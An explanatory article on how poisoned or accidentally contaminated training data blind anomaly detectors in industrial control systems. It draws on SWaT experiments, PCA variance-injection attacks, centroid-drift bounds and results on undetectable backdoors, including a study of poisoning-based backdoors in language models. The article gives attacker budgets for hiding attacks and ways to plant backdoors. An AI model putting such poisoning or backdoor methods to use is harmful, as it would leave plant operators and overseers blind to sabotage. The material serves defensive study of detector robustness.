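# Poisoned Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Networks: How Attacks and Faults Come to Be Classed as Normal

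## How industrial anomaly detectors learn what is normal

An industrial anomaly detector learns from recorded data how a plant normally behaves and raises an alert when the plant departs from that pattern. Operators of water works, power stations and factories use these detectors to catch cyberattacks and failing equipment. If the training data include an attack, a false sensor reading or a period of faulty operation that is treated as normal, the detector may not raise an alert when something similar happens later. Security researchers call this poisoning when someone does it deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

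Process engineers had settled the basic method by the early 1990s, as Blakely recounts in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026). They chose a reference period of normal operation, worked out statistically how the sensor readings varied together during it, and set limits on how far later readings could deviate from that pattern. Many newer detectors use neural networks instead of the older statistics, but they still need a reference period.

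### The parts of a control system

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the networked computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

In a water tank system, for example, a level sensor measures the water's height and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with its set points, the target values that engineers have given it, and controls the actuators, which are an inlet valve that lets water in and a pump that sends water on. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. A typical OT system contains many such control loops, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff watch the level and adjust the set points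 on an operator screen, called a human-machine interface. A supervisory computer gathers data from all the PLCs, and a server called the historian stores past readings and equipment states.

This is a real tank, the first stage of Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small test plant in Singapore whose recorded data have become a common benchmark for detectors. According to the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of iTrust, the research centre that built the plant, it opened in March 2015 and can treat about 19 litres of water a minute. From the tank, the water goes through chemical dosing, fine filtration, removal of chlorine by ultraviolet light, and reverse osmosis, which takes out dissolved impurities. A sixth stage stores the water and cleans the filters. Each stage has its own PLC.

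In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe running the plant continuously for 11 days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. The historian logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, producing 946,722 rows, and the team also captured network traffic. In one attack, they tried to make a tank overflow by shutting off its pump and falsifying its level reading. They labelled the data using a log of their own actions. They report 36 attacks, whereas iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* data page gives 41.

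### Network traffic and process values

Most detectors monitor either the network or the physical process. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks show up in both, so a plant has to run several detectors side by side for full coverage.

A network detector works on records of messages that show which machine contacted which, with what command, about which sensor or pump, and when. Its baseline, the picture of normal behaviour it has learned, might include the supervisory computer polling each PLC at regular intervals. A process detector works on levels, flows, pressures and the states of pumps and valves, and its baseline describes how these change together. For instance, the level should fall when the pump runs and the inlet valve is shut.

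Network and process detectors can pick up the same malware at different stages. In December 2019 iTrust recorded a set of attacks in which malware infected an engineering workstation, copied data out of the historian and disrupted the process. A network detector would register the copying as an unfamiliar flow of data out of the historian. A process detector would probably register nothing until the malware began to interfere with pumps or valves, because copying files doesn't affect the movement of water.

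A worn pump usually reduces the flow or changes the vibration, while the PLC and the supervisory computer keep exchanging the same messages at the same intervals. Faults in communication equipment, however, can change the traffic itself. In a simulated plant, Lenz and colleagues measured an average gap of about 46 milliseconds between packets on one link, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds over a cable and 1.47 over a disturbed wireless channel. A detector that relies on packet timing cannot distinguish such a channel from an attack.

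Process values often don't show the cause of an anomaly either. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) sorted the traces of attacks in three public datasets into five shapes: drift, spike, oscillation, repetition and excessive switching. Ordinary faults can produce some of the same shapes. For example, a slow drift in the tank's level reading may come from an attacker or from a sensor that needs recalibrating.

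Blakely notes that an attacker can design a disturbance to keep each instrument within its normal range, whereas a sticking valve can push readings outside it. A simple high-level or low-level alarm would miss such an attack, but a detector that checks readings against one another might still catch it.

### Why detectors train on normal data alone

A detector can be trained on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks, but these examples are hard to get. Every plant is tailored to its own process, and Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai observe in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) that many of the groups that threaten such plants build new attacks for a specific facility. The survey *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) describes how a classifier trained on known attacks does well on those but worse on patterns absent from its training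 data.

By contrast, plants produce plenty of normal data every day, and the data is fairly regular because machines repeat the same cycles. Most developers therefore train detectors on normal data and treat any large departure from it as suspect, which in principle lets the detectors catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

This choice makes the detector depend heavily on its training data being normal. The detector learns only the shape of the data it receives. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that it learns no boundary between normal and attack. Nothing in the training procedure checks whether the data are in fact normal.

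### From recorded readings to an alert

Engineers first export data from a period of normal operation from the historian, remove invalid rows and put all signals on a common scale, since a tank level in millimetres would otherwise outweigh a valve position of 0 or 1. Kampourakis and colleagues subtract each signal's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and they compute both figures from normal operation only, so that attack periods do not distort the scaling.

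The next step is to fit a model, often an autoencoder. This neural network compresses a set of readings through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. The middle layer is too small to carry every value separately, so the network can reconstruct the readings well only by using regularities among them, such as the link between pump, valve and level. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the sum of squared differences between the readings and their reconstructions.

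Once trained, the network scores new data by its error. In the version that Kravchik and colleagues studied, the score at time k is the largest error on any one signal:

r(k) = max |reconstruction − reading|, taken over all signals at time k

Suppose the level in the training data always fell while the pump ran and the inlet was shut. A false reading now shows a steady level under those conditions. Because this combination was absent from the training data, the network reconstructs something closer to a falling level, so r grows.

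The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alert. Sensors produce brief glitches, and for that reason Kravchik and colleagues require every score in a short window to exceed the threshold:

alert at time t if min r(k) > threshold, taken over the last W readings

A longer window suppresses more false alarms, at the cost of slower detection and a greater chance of missing a short attack.

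Setting the threshold is a trade between missed attacks and false alarms, and researchers measure the two sides with a few standard figures. Recall is the share of real attacks or faults that the detector catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The F1 score combines them on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

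Ozbek and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to give a good F1 score on a labelled validation set, then kept it fixed for the final test. Few plants have the labelled attacks needed to do this. They could instead fix the false-alarm rate in advance, as Blakely does at 0.1%. At that rate, a detector that scores one reading a second would still flag about 86 readings on an uneventful day. Blakely also found that a detection rate measured on a simulated chemical process did not hold on a real sodium test facility, although detectors that ranked well on one tended to rank well on the other.

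On SWaT, with clean training data, the autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of 0.867 and a miss rate of 20%. For every 100 attack readings, it flagged about 80 and raised roughly four false alerts. Miss rates across their eleven detectors ranged from 14% to 42%. These figures count single readings or short windows, so a 20% miss rate does not mean that one attack in five went entirely undetected. An attack that lasts several minutes spans hundreds of readings, and an operator may need only some of them flagged to notice the attack.

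### Concept drift and retraining

A plant's normal operation changes as filters clog, staff alter set points, and the factory switches to a new product. This gradual change, called concept drift, makes an old baseline inaccurate, and its usual symptom is a run of false alarms.

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on SWaT, with the alarm threshold set so that 99% of scores from normal training data fell below it. The detectors should therefore have flagged about 1% of later normal readings, but four of them flagged between 78% and 80%. The fifth, which learns explicit rules of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. These results do not show what had changed in the plant, but the spread between detectors suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the drift.

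A control room can't use a detector that flags most normal operation as anomalous, so operators retrain on recent data. Some detectors retrain continuously. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, 2026) describes one for machines with a regular cycle, such as compressors, whose vibration contains sharp impulses that a simpler method mistakes for faults. The detector's training procedure begins by loading data "without anomalies", so someone has to make sure each time that the data contains none.

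Updating the baseline does not always help, partly because an update can absorb a long attack into it. Shi and colleagues compared fixed and updated baselines across fifteen pairings of detector and dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The average AUC was 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 when they updated every baseline. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only where scores had stayed high for most of the recording.

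### Where wrong data can enter

The sensor is the earliest point where the data can go wrong. If a sensor fails, or an attacker falsifies its output, the PLC, the historian and the detector may all receive the same wrong value, leaving no record of the true value to compare it with.

Training sets also draw on stored records, including historian exports, archived traces, alarm logs and operators' notes. Ozbek and colleagues note that an intruder in the historian, or a fault in the software that prepares the data, can alter stored values without changing the number of records, so counting the records would not reveal the problem.

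Attack data can end up in the normal data by accident when someone forgets to mark an incident, marks the wrong hours, or merges two exports carelessly. SWaT had a mild labelling error. The first version of its "normal" file opened with 30 minutes in which staff were draining the tank, which is maintenance rather than normal operation. iTrust later issued a version without those minutes. Goh and colleagues also report that the plant started empty and took about five hours to fill the first tank, so a model trained on all seven normal days also learns the start-up.

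Vendors are another point of entry because some train or update models on a customer's data, sometimes through remote or cloud access. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, advises operators to find out how vendors use this data and to keep control of where it is stored. Each retraining reopens all these routes. Many systems leave out data that triggered an alert, but a change slow enough to avoid triggering one still enters the training data.

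Several terms describe what can go wrong, and they are easy to confuse:

- A false negative is an attack or fault that the detector classes as normal. It can occur with perfectly clean training data, and how such an ordinary miss differs from one that bad data cause is a separate matter.
- Contamination is the presence of attack, fault or false data in training data that pass as normal, whether by accident or design.
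- Poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change what the detector learns. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places it in the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies part of the data.
- A backdoor is a hidden response, planted during training, that makes a model misclassify inputs carrying a chosen mark. The attacker needs control over some of the training data and also over the later input.
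- Evasion leaves the detector unaltered. The attacker disguises the input so that the detector misses it.

Sources differ on whether "poisoning" has to be deliberate. CISA's guidance, for example, refers to "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". The distinction between poisoning and evasion is clearer, and it affects what an attacker can achieve. Kravchik and colleagues argue that someone who controls only a few sensors may find it very hard to do real physical damage while evading a well-trained detector, because the remaining sensors still report what is happening. Such an attacker has a reason to poison the training data instead.

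## How corrupted training data create misses, and how these differ from ordinary ones

The simplest anomaly detector monitors one sensor and raises an alert when a reading exceeds a limit calculated from past data. Even with a detector this simple, a modest number of bad records in that data can hide an attack.

### A worked example with one sensor

Suppose a pressure sensor's normal readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and engineers set the alert level three standard deviations above the mean, at 56. If the training data are clean, the detector easily flags an attack during which the sensor reads 62.

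Now suppose that nobody noticed an earlier attack, and that its records, all reading 62, make up a share p of the training data. They raise the mean a little. They raise the standard deviation much more, because each record counts by the square of its distance from the mean:

mean = 50 + 12p

variance = 4(1 − p) + 144p(1 − p)

alert level = mean + 3 × √variance

| Share of training records reading 62 | Mean | Standard deviation | Alert level from mean and standard deviation | Alert level from median and median absolute deviation |
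|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 2.00 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 5% | 50.6 | 3.26 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| 7.5% | 50.9 | 3.70 | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| 10% | 51.2 | 4.07 | 63.4 | 57.1 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 5.75 | 70.8 | 62.2 |

When 5% of the training data is corrupted, the alert level rises to about 60.4 and the detector still catches a value of 62. At 10%, the alert level rises to about 63.4 and the detector treats 62 as normal. The change happens at 7.5%, which is about 13 hours in a week of data. A fault that goes unnoticed over a weekend could fill that time more easily than a short attack.

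The same algebra gives the critical share for any attack value. If σ is the normal standard deviation, d is the distance from the normal mean to the attack value, and the limit lies k standard deviations above the mean, the detector stops flagging the attack when p reaches

p = (1 − k²σ²/d²) / (k² + 1)

With k = 3, this share is below 10% however large d is. If one in ten training records had a reading of 1,000, the detector would accept that reading. The extreme records raise the limit that should exclude them, an effect statisticians call masking.

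Contamination also affects readings that never appeared in the training data. At 5% contamination, the detector still catches a reading of 62 but now misses a milder attack that produces a reading of 59. At 10%, it accepts everything up to 63.4. False alarms also almost disappear. If normal readings follow a bell curve, about one in 740 exceeds 56 and practically none exceeds 63.4, so operators may mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

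The last column of the table uses statistics that depend on the rank of the readings rather than their size. The median is the middle reading, and the median absolute deviation is the middle distance from the median. Multiplying that distance by about 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. With 10% contamination, the median moves only from 50 to 50.3 and the alert level only to 57.1, so the detector still flags a reading of 62.

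This protection also has a limit. A statistic's breakdown point is the share of the data an adversary must control to move the statistic as far as they like. It is 50% for the median and the median absolute deviation, and effectively zero for the mean and standard deviation. In this example, though, the median-based detector already accepts 62 when the adversary controls about 30% of the data, well below its breakdown point.

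Far fewer bad records can cause misses in some detectors. One of the models that Ozbek and colleagues tested scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. Five training records with a value of 62 would bring that distance to zero for a new reading of 62, even in an archive of a million records. The detector would then treat readings around 62 as normal, but may still raise an alert at 58. Contamination can therefore raise the alert limit for every attack or let one particular attack through, and this difference affects how easily a test can reveal the contamination.

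### Detectors that compare many signals

A detector that watches many signals can go blind in one direction while its threshold hardly moves. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common statistical method, finds the few directions along which a set of signals varies most. In a water tank, one such direction might combine a running pump with a falling level. The detector splits each new record y into a part that lies along these normal directions and a remainder, and it raises an alert when the remainder is large:

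y = y(normal) + y(remainder)

alert if ‖y(remainder)‖² > threshold

An attack along a normal direction leaves almost no remainder. An attacker can therefore add variation to the training data along the direction of a planned attack, so that PCA treats that direction as normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *ANTIDOTE*, using traffic data from Abilene, an internet backbone network with 12 nodes. They assumed the operator retrained the detector every week, leaving out anything it had flagged. Their attacker planned to flood one route later and prepared by adding useless traffic to it during the training week. The attacker could not remove existing traffic or falsify the measurements.

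The results depended on what the attacker knew. In the earlier *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) considered an attacker who could see only the traffic entering the network at one point. By adding 10% to the average traffic on the affected links, this attacker raised the miss rate from 4% to 24%. In *ANTIDOTE*, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38% with the same increase. The team called such knowledge unrealistic and included the case to find the limits of the method. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions about the traffic, that this attacker would do best to add traffic on the route they planned to flood, even with access to the whole network.

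A gradual attack needed less extra traffic. In the 2008 paper, it had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks in which the extra traffic grew by 5% a week. *ANTIDOTE* tested its gradual attack on artificial traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because the real Abilene data changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week.

Some of these assumptions carry over to a plant. Operators retrain detectors, and someone who controls a sensor can add variation to its readings. But a plant's signals depend on one another physically. Extra variation in a tank level that does not match the flows may trigger an alert while the attacker is still preparing, and the detector would then leave those records out of its training data.

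PCA was also among the more stable methods when Ozbek and colleagues mixed SWaT attack records into the training data without optimising them against the detector. Records from many different attacks probably spread their variation over many directions, while Rubinstein's attacker concentrated it on one. Accidents can also distort the directions PCA learns as normal, as ordinary routing outages did in earlier work that *ANTIDOTE* cites.

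### How far an attacker can move a baseline

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out mathematical limits for a detector that updates its baseline after each new record it accepts as normal. The baseline is a centre, the average of the training records, and a fixed radius. The detector flags any record further from the centre than the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the baseline starts clean and that the attacker knows the model exactly and can add records but not change existing ones.

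Such an attacker does best by adding records at the edge of the accepted region, on the side of the planned attack. The centre then moves towards them. How far it moves depends on how the detector treats old data. Let D be the distance moved, measured in radii, n the number of original training records and i the number of malicious ones:

- If the detector keeps every record, each new one counts for less, and D is at most ln(1 + i/n).
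- If it keeps a fixed number of records and replaces old ones with new ones, D can reach i/n.

To move the centre by three radii from a baseline of 1,000 records, the attacker needs about 19,000 records if the detector keeps all its old data and 3,000 if it discards old data. Keeping everything is safer, but the detector then adapts poorly to concept drift, so operators have a reason to choose the weaker design.

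These figures apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. Normal records, if they continue to arrive, pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new records. The attacker's records push the centre outward by an amount proportional to ν, while the normal ones pull it back by an amount proportional to (1 − ν)D. The two forces balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about a twentieth of a radius on average, and one who controls 20% can move it by at most a quarter of a radius, however long the attack lasts.

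This limit is much more reassuring for the pressure sensor than the earlier calculation. The radius is 6, so the centre would have to move a full radius, from 50 to 56, before the detector accepted 62. For that to happen, half of the new data would have to be contaminated, instead of 7.5%. Most of the difference comes from the fixed radius. In the earlier example, the alert level rose by 7.4 points at 10% contamination, and the larger standard deviation accounted for 6.2 of them. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed because engineers usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and they warn that updating it automatically would expose it to poisoning too.

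The limit also requires the detector to go on accepting normal records. As the centre moves, some normal records end up outside the radius, where they trigger false alarms and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a version that returns to a safe baseline when the false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen level α. The limit becomes

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, D rises only from 0.053 to 0.058.

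Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute, together with 20 known exploits. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that required 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. All the exploits lay close to the boundary, at most 0.18 radii outside it, and an attack that changed the readings more would need a larger share.

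In a plant, the weakest assumption is that the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data. A web server receives requests from many people besides the attacker, but someone who controls a level sensor supplies all of its readings for as long as the falsification lasts. For that signal, ν is close to 1 and the limit offers little protection. True readings from other sensors still restrict what the attacker can do, but the formula doesn't account for them. The assumption of a clean start is also uncertain if the first training set came from an archive that nobody checked, and the radius isn't fixed if software recalculates the threshold at each retraining.

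Similar estimates exist for other detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, derives the expected minimum number of poison records needed to hide an anomaly from three methods that rely on the density of nearby records or on a learned boundary. It compares these estimates with the number needed to hide real anomalies in standard test datasets. An operator could use such an estimate in a risk analysis if the plant's data resemble the data the estimate is based on.

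### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains the detector has more power than someone who can only add data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change known only to the company turns a refusal into an approval. The bank can test the model's accuracy on applications the company has not seen, but random tests would almost never include an application with that change.

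Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind can escape much more thorough testing. Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The altered model checks the small details of the input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A tester who can query the original and altered models, but cannot look inside them, has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature.

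The second construction remains undetectable even if the tester can see the model's weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two relatively simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. Each proof assumes that no efficient program can solve a certain mathematical problem.

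The main assumption would hold if a dishonest vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, trained the plant's detector. The attacker would also need precise control over the detector's later input. Sensor noise could destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of a reading, but an attacker who falsifies the value after it leaves the sensor avoids that problem. The proofs concern classifiers trained on labelled examples. The signature method could plausibly be added to an anomaly detector, which also gives yes-or-no answers, but the second construction does not cover the autoencoders that many industrial detectors use.

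The theorem does not rule out detecting corrupted training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably leave traces that existing statistical methods can find.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on what poisoned data can hide. If an attacker installs a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, the attack works only if the training procedure can learn the rule that separates inputs with the hidden mark from those without it. A defender who has the model and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

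Filing an attack record as normal amounts to mislabeling it, so Kaneko's result is encouraging for plants. However, the proof does not cover detectors trained only on normal data, or attackers who alter the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret. Examples of the hidden mark are also difficult to get. Kaneko points out that access to a model does not by itself provide them and that an attacker can make them rare. A plant may have none until after an incident.

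### Four kinds of miss

With contamination and poisoning, as with evasion and ordinary false negatives, the detector raises no alarm during an attack or fault. The four differ in their causes and in what engineers can do about them. In the table below, a clean test is a test on correctly labelled data that nobody has tampered with.

| | Ordinary false negative | Evasion | Accidental contamination | Poisoning |
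|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the blind spot? | Nobody. It follows from the model, the sensors and the threshold. | The attacker found a weakness that already existed. | Nobody. It depends on which event entered the data. | The attacker, within the limits of the data they control. |
| When did it arise? | During design or training, or by chance when noise hides an event. | The weakness came first. The disguise comes at the time of the attack. | Before or during training. | Before or during training. |
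| Does it recur? | Sometimes. Noise varies, but a design weakness remains. | Yes, if the attacker can repeat the disguise. | Yes, when a similar event happens. | Yes, and the attacker can choose when. |
| Do clean tests reveal it? | Usually, if they include similar events. | Only if they include disguised attacks. | Only if they include that type of event. | Only if they include the attacker's chosen event. |
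| What repairs it? | A better model, more sensors or a different threshold. | Signals that are harder to falsify, or a model that resists the disguise. | Removing the bad records and retraining. | Removing the bad records, closing the attacker's route and retraining. |

An attacker who poisons the training data does the difficult work before the attack, rather than during it as in evasion. In the pressure example, an attacker whose records already make up 10% of the training data can simply let the sensor read 62.

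An accidental blind spot covers whatever abnormal behavior happened to be in the training data. If a valve was failing when the data were collected, the detector may miss the next failing valve but still catch most attacks. A saboteur who knows about the blind spot could then use it to evade the detector. The categories describe how a miss came about, and one incident can belong to more than one, as this one would to both accidental corruption and evasion.

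Blind spots from bad data can also renew themselves. Once a detector accepts an event as normal, it stops flagging similar events, so their records enter the training data too. If no similar event occurs, the old records eventually drop out of the training data of a detector that uses a fixed-length window, and the blind spot may fade.

Clean tests are harder to arrange than the table suggests, because engineers often divide one archive into training and test data, so missing labels affect both. If an unmarked attack at 62 appears in the test data as normal, a detector that misses it seems correct, and flagging it looks like a false alarm. An engineer who adjusts the threshold to improve the test result will then make the blind spot worse. Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test data clean to isolate the effect of contaminated training data, and they acknowledge that this may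 be optimistic for real plants.

To repair the detector, engineers have to find the bad records. If they retrain on the same archive without removing them, the alert level in the pressure example will be 63.4 again. Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor that a dishonest vendor built in. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

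### What repeated checks and test scores can hide

Engineers often rely on repeated checks to make up for an imperfect detector. If each of five checks has a 20% chance of missing an attack, and the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%

That is about one attack in 3,100. But if the detector has learned to classify the attack as normal, all five checks can miss it every time.

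The average miss rate does not distinguish these cases. One detector might have an independent 20% chance of missing an attack each time it checks, while another always misses one fifth of attack types and always catches the rest. Both have a recall of 80% on an even mix of attacks. If each attack is checked five times, the first detector misses 0.032% of attacks and the second still misses 20%.

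Even a small blind spot can cause more misses than random error does. Suppose that a detector always misses one type of attack, which makes up 1% of all attacks, and that each check has an independent 20% chance of missing any other attack. After five checks, the detector will still have missed about 1.03% of all attacks, roughly 32 times as many as without the blind spot. This calculation assumes that attackers don't favor the hidden type. An attacker who created the blind spot will probably use it, so their chance of evading detection may be close to 100%.

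Real checks are rarely independent. Five readings taken a second apart come from almost the same plant state and pass through the same model. Five different models may all miss the same attacks or faults if engineers trained them on the same historian export. A manual gauge reading, or a detector trained on separately recorded network traffic, gives better protection because its errors have different causes.

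Overall test scores can hide a new blind spot as well. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 test attacks, each of a different type, and contamination then hides one of those 80. Recall falls from 80% to 79%. If the test attacks are a random sample of possible attacks, the standard error of the original figure is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points

A drop of one point is well within that uncertainty. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 6,400 independent test attacks. The 36 attacks that Goh and colleagues reported for SWaT would give a standard error of 6.7 points at the same recall. The version of SWaT that Ozbek and colleagues prepared contains 54,621 attack readings, and counting each one separately makes the uncertainty look much smaller. But readings within one attack resemble one another, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of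 independent attacks would.

Comparing detectors attack by attack is more informative than comparing their overall recall. If engineers run the old detector, which has 80% recall, and the retrained one on the same 100 attacks, they can see which attacks went from caught to missed. They still have to decide whether contamination caused the change, since retraining can also alter a few results by chance. If the test set doesn't include the attack that contamination hides, recall stays at 80% and the comparison doesn't reveal the miss.

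Whether a test reveals the damage depends on the type of detector. In the pressure example, the alert level rises for every attack, so a test with a range of moderate attacks would show a clear loss of recall. The detector that measures the distance to nearby records loses the ability to detect attacks only in a small region around 62, which a test could easily miss.

### Objections to the distinction

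Ordinary misses can also be systematic. Even when trained on clean data, the pressure detector never flags a steady reading of 55, because its alert level is 56. An attack that holds the pressure at 55 will go undetected every time, and checking five times is no better than checking once. Repeated misses alone therefore do not prove that the training data were corrupted.

A better test is whether the detector would have caught the event without the suspect records. Engineers can remove those records, retrain the model in the same way and run the event again. In the pressure example, removing them brings the alert level back to 56. The detector then flags 62 but still misses 55, so the bad records caused the miss at 62 and the design caused the one at 55. With a neural network, engineers would need to repeat the training several times, because random starting weights can change the result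 slightly. They also need to know which records to suspect, and they may not know this after a careful attack.

This test identifies contamination but not intent. The same records could come from an attacker or from an employee who forgot to mark an incident, and the detector would learn the same thing either way. Only other evidence, such as access logs or signs of tampering in the historian, can show whether the contamination was deliberate.

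The other objection is that the operator gets no alert from the detector in any of the four cases. This is also true during the incident, and the water or pressure does the same damage whatever caused the miss. An alarm or shutdown system based on fixed engineering limits helps against all four kinds of miss, provided it receives true readings.

The cause of a miss does matter when engineers try to prevent the next one. In the contaminated pressure example, lowering the alert level from three standard deviations to 2.5 would bring it down to 61.4, and the detector would flag a reading of 62 again. Changing the alert level doesn't work for the detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest record. The stored attack records give a reading of 62 a score of zero, the lowest possible, so no useful threshold can separate it from normal readings. Engineers have to find and remove those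 records.

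## Experiments with attack records mixed into training data

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by taking some attack records from a labelled recording, adding them to the training data as normal records, and retraining the detector. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues did this with eleven detectors on the SWaT data. With 1% contamination, the F1 scores of some detectors fell by half or more, while those of others hardly changed.

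### The SWaT benchmark

The team contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds attack records chosen at random. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise changes some normal records by random amounts, about 15% as large as each signal's usual variation, without adding any attack records.

They set budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the number of clean training records. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which fix a program's random choices, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. After each run, they chose a new threshold on clean, labelled validation data and then evaluated the detector on clean test data.

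The last column of the table gives each detector's largest drop in F1 across all twelve combinations of method and budget.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Miss rate, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of the training data around it, from 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
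| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
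| Histogram detector | How common each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to groups of similar records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation Forest | How easily random cuts separate it from other records | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre calculated without the outermost records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Much of the damage occurred at the lowest injection rate. With 1% random injection, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for nearest neighbours, from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based detector and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. In their worst runs, the three detectors that rely on neighbours scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a detector that flagged every reading, which would score about 0.22 because 12% of the readings are attacks. Each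 of the three missed roughly 70% or more of attack readings in at least one setting.

The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to about 0.566 at the 10% budget. PCA lost at most 0.045, and the one-class SVM lost at most 0.068.

Feature noise had little effect on any detector. This noise is small and averages out, so the result does not apply to a sensor that drifts in one direction or to an attacker who falsifies readings consistently.

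### Why detectors that use neighbours suffer most

A nearest-neighbour detector compares each reading with only the few training records most similar to it. As in the earlier example with five stored pressure readings, a few attack records are therefore enough to make a similar attack look normal, however much normal data the training set contains.

To save computing time, Ozbek and colleagues trained these detectors on a sample of 50,000 records. If 1% of the sample came from attacks, it contained about 500 attack records, or roughly one for every two minutes of attack in the recording. A plant's state often changes little over a few minutes, so a new reading from a long attack would have several close neighbours that the detector had learned as normal.

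SWaT's attack readings are also very unevenly distributed across attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-hour disruption of the filtration stage that makes up about two thirds of the dataset's attack time. About two thirds of randomly chosen attack records therefore come from this one event. A detector that learns it as normal can miss most of the attack readings in a random test sample even if it still catches the other attacks.

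Other detectors summarise the whole training set, so a single record has little influence. The histogram detector counts how often each signal falls into each of ten ranges, and an extra 1% of records barely changes the counts. Isolation Forest builds 100 decision trees, each from 256 randomly chosen records, and flags readings that a few random cuts can separate from the others. With 1% attack records added, an average tree contains only two or three of them, so attacks remain easy to separate.

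The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that processes readings in order, lost half its score at 1% contamination even though it does not use neighbours. It is flexible enough to learn a small group of unusual patterns alongside the normal ones, while PCA is much less able to do this. The minimum covariance determinant lost more than PCA did, although it is designed to resist outliers and leaves out the outermost records when it calculates its centre.

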